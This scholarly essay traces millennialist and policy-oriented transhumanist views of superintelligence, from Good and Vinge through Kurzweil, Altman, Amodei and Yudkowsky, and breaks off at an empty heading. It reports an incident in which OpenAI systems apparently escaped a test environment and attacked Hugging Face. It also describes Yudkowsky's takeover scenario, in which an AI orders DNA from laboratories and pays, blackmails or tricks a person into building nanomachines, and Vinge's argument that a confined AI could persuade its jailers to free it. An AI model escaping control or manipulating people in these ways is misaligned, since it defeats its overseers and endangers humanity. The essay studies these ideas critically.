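# Millennialist and policy-oriented strands in transhumanist thought about superintelligence

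## Transhumanism, superintelligence and the meaning of millennialism

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits of the human body and mind, such as ageing and bounded intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have coined the word. In a 1957 book quoted in Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole if it wished, and that this belief needed a name. Bostrom, a leading transhumanist and then a philosopher at Oxford, traces the movement to Enlightenment humanism, with its trust in science and critical reason. Since the 1990s, transhumanists have also argued about machines that might outthink everyone. They disagree over whether such machines would bring human history to a sudden end, whether good or bad, or would pose a danger that governments and researchers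 can reduce, as they try to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

The organised movement began in southern California in the late 1980s with the Extropians, who gathered around the philosopher Max More. They hoped for indefinite lifespans and for ways to copy the mind into a machine, and they expected the state to become irrelevant. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, a more academic and politically mixed body that renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its central project was what Yudkowsky then called Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose makers have given it goals that are good for humanity. In 2004 Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the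 Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, with Hughes as its executive director. Hughes is a technoprogressive, a left-of-centre transhumanist who wants state action to make new technologies safe and widely available.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain. A program that beats every human at chess and can do nothing else does not qualify. The classic argument that such an intellect would change everything comes from a British statistician, I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. "Ultraintelligent" was his word for much the same thing, and the argument takes up only a few lines of his paper:

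1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same in their turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People therefore need make no further invention after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

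Step 3 is fairly secure. If people managed to build a machine that designs better than they do, it should be able to improve on their work. Step 4 is less secure, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow and did not dwell on this difficulty. He did consider a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answered that the machine could gradually rebuild itself instead.

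Yudkowsky later stated the missing condition in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007): each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Let *r* be the average number of further improvements that each one triggers. If *r* stays below one, a single initial improvement leads to 1/(1 − *r*) improvements in all, counting itself, which is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* stays above one, the improvements grow like a chain reaction until they meet some physical limit. Whether there will be an explosion is thus an empirical question about *r* that we cannot answer from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

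The answer may also depend on what the machines are improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while expanding chip production requires building new factories. People would have more time to react to an intelligence explosion that needed all three loops than to one that needed only software.

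The proviso in step 5 is often left out. Bostrom's history ends its quotation just before it, and Good omitted it when he restated the claim in his conclusions. Yet much of the later dispute among transhumanists is about this proviso: whether anyone can make the machine docile, who should try, and whether governments have a part in it. Good was undecided between hope and fear. He opened by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he also allowed that the human race might become redundant. Using an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he suggested that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses, but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

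He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His prediction about the design has held up better. He guessed that it would be a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and good with language.

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In physics, a singularity is the centre of a black hole, where the known laws no longer yield predictions. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human affairs in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word to machine intelligence in a 1993 paper. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman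 intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Broadly, the Singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence ends human-directed or predictable history. A Singularitarian expects it and thinks people should work towards it or shape it. Many transhumanists are not Singularitarians. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some transhumanists thought the event likely, while others thought it more likely that artificial intelligence would never bring very sudden and dramatic change.

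The word "Singularity" covers several different claims, and Yudkowsky wrote his 2007 post because he was tired of people conflating them. He gave each claim a modest version and a strong one.

He associates the sense "accelerating change" with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the modest version, technological advances speed up further advances, so anyone who expects the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much will change. In the strong version, progress also follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive.

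Vinge's sense of the singularity is the "event horizon". The modest claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind from the present, and stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a superior mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist.

Good proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. The modest version is that smarter minds could work on becoming smarter still, while the strong version is that this process becomes a runaway chain reaction, with *r* above one.

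The modest claims support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend today's trend in computing power through the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict the state of the world in 2099. This contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, which holds that no such prediction is possible, and the strong explosion claim, which holds that progress would no longer follow the old trend once machines were doing the research.

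The claims also do not imply one another. Computing power could double every couple of years for decades without any machine becoming able to redesign itself. An intelligence explosion could come after a long stagnation, if somebody found the right idea. Neither acceleration nor an explosion implies total unpredictability. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict with some confidence who will win. The strong event horizon claim, if true, would count equally against predictions of paradise and of doom.

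None of these claims settles whether the result will be good or bad, or whether anyone can influence it, and these questions matter most in the dispute among transhumanists. Two people may accept all of Good's argument, and one may conclude that humanity is about to be saved while the other calls for official inspections.

### Millennialism and its types

The word "millennialism" comes from the Latin for a thousand. In the Book of Revelation, Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the final judgement, and Christians have argued ever since about whether to take the passage literally. The historian Norman Cohn, whose *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) shaped the modern study of the subject, widened the term to cover movements that expect the faithful to be saved as a group, on earth, soon and suddenly, by supernatural agents, and into a life that is perfect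 and not merely better. *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974), by the political scientist Michael Barkun, treats such movements as consequences of local disasters, according to its publisher.

Hughes, in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), cites both men for a shorter definition of millennialism as the expectation that the present world will perish and a perfect one will replace it. He leaves out the supernatural agents, and he counts revolutionary socialism and fascism as millennial although both claimed secular foundations. Many scholars of religion now also treat secular movements as millennial. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of such movements, includes secular groups, especially those that draw on religious themes without acknowledging them.

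Cohn's full list does not count anyone as a millennialist who expects engineers to build a superintelligence by ordinary means, however soon they expect it and however much they hope for from it. The wider definition includes some of these people, but it groups expectations by their form, regardless of why people hold them. CenSAMM also reproduces a list of features that recur in millenarian movements, including charismatic leaders, the breaking of taboos and the reinterpretation of disappointed hopes, but a group could have all of these features and still be right about the future.

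Christian theologians divide millennial belief into types, and Hughes borrows the types because each gives a different role to human action.

Premillennialists expect things to get worse until rescue comes from outside. In the version now familiar in the United States, the Antichrist presides over a period of tribulation, God lifts the righteous out of it, and Christ returns to defeat evil and establish his kingdom. Believers can neither hasten these events nor change how they end. The best they can do is save as many souls as possible beforehand. Hughes finds a secular counterpart in one reading of Marx, which holds that the impersonal workings of capitalism will impoverish the world's workers and then unite them in revolution. On this reading, revolutionaries have little to do except explain the process to the workers.

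Amillennialists believe the kingdom is already under way, even though bad things still happen. Augustine's version became the official doctrine of the early Church, which saw itself as slowly spreading righteousness and forbade attempts to calculate the date of the end. In this view, the human task is to belong to the right institution and uphold it. Hughes's secular example is the orthodox Communist outside the Soviet Union or China who believed that Stalin or Mao had already built a paradise, and that the rest of humanity would eventually share it.

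Postmillennialists believe that people must build the kingdom first, and that Christ's return will either follow their work or be its completion. This belief has inspired campaigners against slavery and alcohol, as well as present-day far-right movements that want Christian rule. Hughes sees Leninism as its secular form, in which history has a direction but the working class may wander for centuries unless a revolutionary vanguard leads it.

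Marxism is the secular example for each form of millennialism. A single doctrine, including a belief about superintelligence, can therefore take any of these forms, depending on what its followers think is left for them to do. Susannah Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, suggests that optimistic hope for technology could be a kind of postmillennialism, since people would create the golden age by gradual action in the present. Hughes notes a rival picture, the "Techno-rapture", in which early adopters merge with the machines and everyone else stays behind. This is much closer to premillennialism.

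The religion scholar Catherine Wessinger has proposed categories of millennialism that are less tied to Christianity. One of them, "avertive" millennialism, is the belief that a great catastrophe is coming but that the right human response can prevent it and bring collective salvation. A slightly looser definition could include people who want treaties and safety research, so the scholarly vocabulary does not by itself separate the two sides of the transhumanist dispute.

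Hughes reserves "apocalypticism" for millennial expectation with a pessimistic ending, either a cataclysm or the end of history. Scholars of religion use the word more broadly, often for visions that end well, as Robert Geraci does in his phrase "Apocalyptic AI". Messianism is the belief that a particular person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about the good outcome. Hughes warns his fellow transhumanists against four biases: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalism and messianism.

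The term "millennialist" usually comes from outsiders or opponents. CenSAMM observes that liberal political writing has used such language to discredit rivals on the left and right as fanatics. Hughes reports that most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison with millennialism and insist that they are extrapolating from scientific evidence. In his post, Yudkowsky mocks the charge of "geek religion" by listing it as a fourth meaning of "Singularity", which people invent after reading a blog post about a newspaper article.

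Transhumanists in the millennialist strand expect superintelligence to bring a sudden and total break, whether they welcome that break or fear it. Those in the policy-oriented strand treat superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They think research priorities, regulation and collective action can reduce that risk.

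## The case that superintelligence will soon transform everything

Those who expect a total break with the past argue that computers will soon make minds greater than ours possible, and that such minds will change everything else. Vernor Vinge's short 1993 paper is mostly about the consequences of such minds. Ray Kurzweil has written much more about the computers, because he thinks he can use their history to estimate when the break will come.

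### Vinge on superhuman minds and the limits of prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than ours. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Someone who thinks artificial intelligence will fail would still have to rule out the other three routes. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on its steady progress over the previous few decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

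He expected the change to be fast because of how minds solve problems. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, which takes generations. People can imagine what would happen instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A greater mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be as far from us as we are from other animals. Developments once thought to be a million years away might then arrive within a century.

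This is also why Vinge thought prediction would fail. Our models of the future assume that people will do the thinking. He wrote that science-fiction writers noticed the problem early, because those who extrapolated most carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". A human-like mind that ran very fast would be only "weakly superhuman", and we might still guess what it would do. Vinge was more interested in minds that differ from ours in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind could run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time without reaching a single human insight.

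Vinge did not think anyone could confine a superintelligence or successfully ban it. He compared confinement to being locked in your house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you. Within a few years of your own time, you could surely think of helpful advice for them that would also set you free. He thought a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which outlaws it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He believed this would hold even if every government were terrified of the result. He did not discuss treaties or inspections, which are meant to address the fear of being overtaken.

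He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people thought, in which case the hardware of 1992 might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because designers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up.

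Vinge thought human extinction was possible if the Singularity came, and he looked for a better path in what he called intelligence amplification. His suggestions included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought this approach would be much easier than pure artificial intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. It would also let people take part in the change. He had hoped to show that it was safer too, but admitted he could not. Amplifying a few individuals might create a sinister elite, and humans have an evolved tendency toward deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

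Vinge is less of a fatalist than his talk of inevitability suggests. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche that nobody can stop, but he thought people could still choose how it starts. He was unsure which initial conditions they should choose.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, who founded companies that made software for reading print and recognising speech, explains in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) why he expects progress to keep speeding up.

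In Kurzweil's account, the rate rises because engineers use each generation of tools to make the next. They designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when Kurzweil contributed to Edge's *What's Your Law?*, they were designing computers on workstations that worked out many of the details. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up the work further.

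Progress in any one technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then rapid, then flat as the technology approaches its limits. Kurzweil argues that engineers then switch to a new technology, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He counts five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The evidence for his argument is that engineers had already made four such switches, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they will find a successor every time they need one.

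If the computing power that a fixed sum buys keeps doubling every 18 months, it will double 20 times in thirty years and grow about a million-fold (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If each doubling takes 24 months, there will be only 15 doublings, and growth will be about 33,000-fold. Mistaking one doubling time for the other would therefore put the thirty-year forecast off by a factor of 32.

Kurzweil claims that computing power doubles faster and faster. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years in the period before 1950 to one year by 2000. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book of that year, gives a small model of why. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional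 to knowledge (*V* = c₁*W*), and that people add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power (d*W*/d*t* = c₂*V*). Together these give d*W*/d*t* = c₁c₂*W*, so knowledge grows in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

The case depends mostly on an assumption about how fast knowledge grows. Suppose doubling computing power made researchers only 1.4 times as productive, because the easy discoveries were already behind them. Knowledge would then grow roughly as the square of time, which is much slower than any exponential. Kurzweil defends his assumption as conservative, since one innovation often multiplies the effect of another, and his twentieth-century data do fit the faster curve. But data about the past don't settle whether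 discoveries will get harder.

The predicted dates depend a good deal on which curve we extend. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his data implies that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023, and that of the whole human race in about 2049. If we start from the same value for 2000 but assume a plain doubling every 18 months, the dates become 2033 and 2083.

Kurzweil also believes that political events barely affect the curve. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that the Great Depression, the two world wars and the Cold War had left no visible mark on it. The investor Steve Jurvetson drew the same lesson from Kurzweil's graph in Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), where he described innovation as independent of the economy. Kurzweil credits competition. He argues that progress consists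 of millions of small improvements that each pay for themselves. When he sold speech-recognition software, customers would pay perhaps a quarter of the price for the previous version and nothing for the one before that. A firm that stopped improving its products went out of business whatever the state of the economy, so he thinks stopping progress would require ending capitalism.

This is a good reason to think that a recession will not stop computing, but a weaker reason to think that governments cannot influence it. Kurzweil illustrates his five technologies with five machines, and governments used three of them, for counting the 1890 census, breaking German codes and launching the first spacecraft. The wars on his graph gave governments a reason to buy computers. The major powers never jointly tried to slow computing down in the period he covers, so we cannot infer from his record what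 would happen if they did.

### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil said that fast hardware was necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, so he also needed an argument about software. His main proposal was to copy the design of the human brain. Researchers could slice and scan a frozen brain, or by about 2030 send billions of blood-cell-sized robots through the capillaries of a living one. They would then work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. He presented the engineer Lloyd Watts's computer model of human hearing, which could locate and identify sounds, as a first success.

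To show that the task was manageable, Kurzweil pointed out that the human genome holds only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant. He put the brain's initial design at around 100 million bytes, the size of Microsoft Word at the time. But a genome is more like a recipe than a blueprint. It produces a brain only with the help of a living cell and years of experience, so the brain may still be very hard to understand even if its initial design is short.

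He also thought that machines would learn by reading, and that by the 2010s they would be able to take in the world's books and journals. Today's language models were built by a method much closer to this than to brain scanning. His conclusion, like Vinge's, could therefore hold even if his favourite route failed.

Kurzweil argues that his forecast would hardly change even if his estimate of the brain's computing power were badly wrong. At his rate of growth, underestimating it by a factor of a thousand would delay the date by about nine years, and by a factor of a million, about seventeen. This is a sound answer to doubts about the amount of computing needed, but it doesn't help if a new idea is also needed, because nobody can say how many doublings of computing power would make up for not having it.

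Once a machine reached the human level, he expected it to surpass that level immediately. His company had spent years training one computer to recognise continuous speech, and could then copy the skill to another machine in seconds. People cannot share what they know in this way. A machine that understood as well as a person would also have a computer's speed and memory. This part of the case is strong because it depends only on the ordinary advantages of software and does not require an intelligence explosion.

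### From intelligence to the end of death and scarcity

According to the jacket of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), people will reverse ageing and illness, stop pollution, and solve world hunger and poverty, and even death will become a solvable problem. None of this follows from intelligence alone, because somebody has to turn the new ideas into medicines and goods.

For goods, Kurzweil relies on nanotechnology, molecular-scale machinery that could make almost any physical product cheaply. For medicine, he relies on "longevity escape velocity", the point at which research adds more than a year to your remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. An accident could still kill you. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he says that people who look after their health will reach this point between 2029 and 2035. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still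 Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports his claim that the first person who will live to 1,000 may already have been born.

The more radical remedy for death is to move the mind out of the body. The best-known description is in *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which also supplied the hardware trend that Vinge used. In Moravec's thought experiment, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of brain and builds a simulation of it. The patient presses a button to switch between the original layer and the simulation. When the patient can no longer tell them apart, the surgeon removes the original and moves on to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and, if all has gone well, the patient is still talking from inside a computer. Moravec held that a person is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter, so nothing essential has been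 lost.

Kurzweil is drawn to this view but sees the difficulty. If someone scanned him while he slept, started the copy, and then told him that his old brain was no longer needed, he would object that he was still there. Yet replacing his neurons a few at a time seems harmless and leads to the same result. He leaves the puzzle unsolved. Copying a mind therefore abolishes death only if Moravec is right about what a person is, which more computing power cannot establish.

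Cheap production won't end scarcity for people who can't pay, and the machines that make goods cheap may also take away people's wages. Kurzweil accepted this in an interview for TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, where he said that society would need to give everyone a stipend. That stipend would require legislation, so even the abundance he predicts depends partly on politics.

### Optimism, acceptance and fear of war

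Kurzweil is hopeful largely because he expects people to merge with the machines. Tiny robots in the brain would connect our neurons to far larger artificial networks, and it would become pointless to ask where the human ended. He wrote in 2001 that the Singularity was the goal of our civilisation, and that evolution moves towards what people have called God without ever arriving. He insisted that these were comments on the outcome and that his forecasts rested on economics and data. He also took seriously the risk that self-replicating nanorobots might consume everything around them, or that a hostile government might put them in the water supply. He rejected the computer scientist Bill Joy's call to give up whole fields of research, but supported narrower prohibitions and regulatory oversight.

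In *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, with roughly the mental power of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and, by about 2040, a human. Robots would then do all the work. Governments could tax the automated companies to pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. People who stayed biological would live comfortably on Earth, while those who wanted to remake themselves as machines would have to go into space. In the long run, he thought robots might well displace biological humans altogether, and this did not much trouble him. He regarded the robots as our children, and held that parents should give their children every advantage and step aside once they themselves have nothing more to contribute.

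You might object that children's success does not usually cause their parents to die out, and that a person can want good descendants without wanting to be the last of their species. Moravec's calm depends on caring more about the survival of minds and culture than about that of people now alive.

Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains from reconfigurable chips, expected many people to resist being superseded by machines. *The Artilect War* (2005) predicts a conflict over "artilects", his word for artificial intellects trillions of times more capable than ours. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next stage of evolution, while "Terrans" would be ready to kill to prevent it, because they could never rule out that an artilect would treat humans as we treat insects. Each side would think the stakes too high for compromise, and de Garis expected a war fought with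 late twenty-first-century weapons to kill billions. He sided with the Cosmists, though with obvious misgivings.

De Garis's forecast requires artilects to develop slowly enough for people to see them coming and form parties and armies. A sudden intelligence explosion would be over before anyone could mobilise. He also gives human choice a larger role than Kurzweil does, since the Terrans might win.

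### What laboratory leaders keep and drop

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) stands by his 1999 prediction that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He still expects humans to merge with machines around 2045, when, according to Publishers Weekly, he thinks people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. The larger change is that others now make similar predictions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in a post quoted in Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away.

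Altman went further in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, declaring that "the takeoff has started". Like Kurzweil, he describes exponential progress driven by feedback. Researchers already use AI to speed up AI research, which he calls a "larval" form of self-improvement. He says that robots might later build more robots and data centres, and that the price of intelligence should eventually fall close to that of electricity. He expects both intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s.

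Altman drops the idea that the change will come as a shock. He expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, and each new wonder to soon become routine. Kurzweil had also said that the curve is smooth and the growth always finite, but he thought that unenhanced people would experience it as a rupture. Altman replies in effect that an exponential looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. He is right about the mathematics, but it does not follow that people can adapt at any speed. The essay also does not promise immortality. And although Altman writes that we are "past the event horizon", he makes predictions for 2026, 2027 and the decade after, which Vinge would have thought impossible from there.

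Altman adds two conditions that the older forecasts mostly left out. Researchers must first solve the alignment problem, which means reliably getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term. Society must then make superintelligence cheap and keep it from being concentrated in one person, company or country. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman tries to persuade readers that all will be well when by default it plainly will not. They disagree about how hard the conditions are to meet, and Altman's essay gives hardly any argument on that point.

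Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published a more detailed case in October 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, all working much faster than people. He guessed that they could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He rejected an instant transformation because experiments take time however intelligent the researcher, data may be missing, and laws and habits slow things down. These limits supply much of what Kurzweil's argument leaves out about how intelligence produces results, and the forecast is still extraordinary. Amodei also disliked hearing company leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

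By July 2026 Altman was saying that we are in the singularity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk said the same in response to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which OpenAI's systems had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He said the systems were still pursuing a task that people had set them and had shown no ability to choose their own goals or sustain themselves. OpenAI had also been able to shut them down.

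Altman and Jackson mean different things by "singularity", so they could agree on every fact here. If it means a period of very fast progress in which people remain in charge, Altman may well be right that it has begun, but Vinge and Good were describing the end of that period.

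## The case for a small group building a safe superintelligence first

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a break as abrupt as any that Vinge described, but he thought its outcome would depend on a few programmers. The first superintelligence could protect everyone from then on if they gave it the right goals, but nobody would have a second chance if they got the goals wrong. In 2000, when he set up the Singularity Institute with money from his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, he worried more about being too slow than about getting the goals wrong.

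### From speed to safety

In *The Plan to Singularity*, written around the time of the founding, Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and that AI was the best candidate for creating the Singularity. He therefore planned to build an AI before anyone built the nanotechnology. It would be a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its added intelligence to redesign itself again. *Is Rushing Friendly AI Our Best Hope of Preventing Grey Goo* quotes an early timetable that appears to be the institute's own. In that timetable, "our final-stage AI" would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but this was described as a guess that depended heavily on funding.

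Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes two web pages from 2002 on which the institute made its case to donors. On one, the institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else, and answered that it knew of no better way to turn a given sum into real good for the greatest number of people. On the other, it presented smarter-than-human AI as a direct way of solving cancer, AIDS, world hunger and poverty. If one invention would solve all these problems, a dollar that brings it closer helps with all of them. But the value of that dollar depends on how much sooner it makes the invention arrive and how likely the invention is to turn out well, and we can't infer either from the size of the potential benefit.

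By then Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that superintelligence would turn out well by itself. He later recalled that he had once assumed any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, in which case only speed would matter. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated it as an open question whether such a mind would be helpful or hostile, and tried to design goals that would make it benevolent. Gleiberman regards the later emphasis on safety as a way of making transhumanism respectable. She is right that the institute went on promising wonders, but it was already working on safety a year before it published those appeals to donors.

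The official aim eventually changed too. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later summary of the institute's work by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had by then reversed his old priorities. He could accept a world in which nobody managed to build AI, but not one in which somebody built it and failed to make it Friendly (he capitalized the word to mark it as a technical term). He still feared nanotechnology and still wanted AI to come first, because a Friendly AI could help people control nanotechnology, while cheap nanocomputers would make it easier to build an AI that nobody understood.

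### Why the first superintelligence might settle the future

The fullest statement of the case is a chapter by Yudkowsky (2008), "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. The main argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI may go from less than human ability to far more in a very short time.
2. Its goals will not be good unless its makers know how to make them good.
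3. The first AI to cross some threshold of ability may be able to stop all its rivals, so its goals may settle the future for good.
4. Therefore the most important task is to work out how to design those goals before anyone builds such an AI.

The first premise is Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky supports it with the story of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. For weeks the team piled up layers of graphite and uranium, and this number rose towards one. After they added the 57th layer, Fermi had the control rods withdrawn and the number reached 1.0006. Each generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so there were 1,200 generations in two minutes. Since 1.0006¹²⁰⁰ is about two, the reaction doubled every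 two minutes. It was this slow only because a few of the neutrons take around ten seconds to appear. If the reaction had not depended on these delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same 1.0006.

A slow research programme can still produce an AI that improves itself quickly, so the pace of AI research is a poor guide to how fast such an AI would progress. Yudkowsky also points out that a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution enlarged it gradually, yet at some point our ancestors became able to do things that no other animal could.

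The reactor shows that a jump can follow from steady work, but not that AI will make one. Fermi could use theory to predict between which layers the reaction would become self-sustaining, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky admits that he cannot do the calculation for AI. He thinks sharp jumps are more likely than not, and adds that a cautious planner should assume them in any case.

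To support the second premise, he argues that we expect other minds to resemble ours because every powerful intelligence we have met was human. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave stories about God to people who firmly believed that God could be in many places at once. When these people retold the stories, they slipped into describing a God who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake somewhat less often.

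Yudkowsky argues that very few of the goals a machine could have are good for people, so its makers have to choose one of those few and succeed in building it in. He does not conclude that an AI would be hostile. He accuses both optimists and pessimists of the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, his name for assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would do so only if its goals led it to. Likewise, being able to cure every disease or kill everyone doesn't mean that it will do either.

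They might fail in two ways. In a technical failure, the program does not do what its makers think it does. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that engineers train machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices, and then reward more powerful machines for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might behave perfectly while it was weak, because it could only make people smile by helping them. Once it was strong enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. He cited a neural network that the army wanted to spot tanks, but that supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He conceded that the story may be apocryphal, and Hibbard replied that the analogy did not hold for machines that learn from rewards in general. But Yudkowsky's main point, that a machine's good behaviour while its makers are in charge is weak evidence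 of how it will behave afterwards, does not depend on the tank story.

In a philosophical failure, the makers build the machine they intended, but its goal is the wrong one. Yudkowsky's example is well-meaning programmers who make their favourite political system the machine's goal, as nineteenth-century idealists might have done with communism. Those idealists wanted people to be happy and guessed that communism would achieve this, but a machine with communism as its goal could never revise the guess.

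Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already proposed a more flexible goal. Very roughly, the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree. This keeps the programmers' politics out of the goal, but they must still decide how the machine should extrapolate people's wishes and how much agreement is enough. The proposal was also very provisional. Yudkowsky joked that an unexpected insight planned for late June would make it out of date, and then added a note that the insight had taken two days.

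The third premise requires a way for a program to gain power over the physical world, and Yudkowsky sketched one. In his scenario, the AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, then emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make them to order and ship them by courier. Someone the AI has paid, blackmailed or tricked mixes the vials. The proteins form a crude machine that builds a better one, and the process repeats until the AI can rearrange matter as it likes. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take a week, which would seem like more than 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours. An AI that did not care about us could then use the atoms we are made of for something else, without needing to fight us.

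Each step in Yudkowsky's scenario is a separate guess, and the last is the boldest. Dario Amodei points out that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, and this applies fully to a protein machine that nobody has ever built. Yudkowsky answers that a greater mind would find a better route than his. That is reasonable, but it means that refuting any particular route would not change his mind, and that his example gives doubters little reason to agree with him.

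### Unanimous, majority and local strategies

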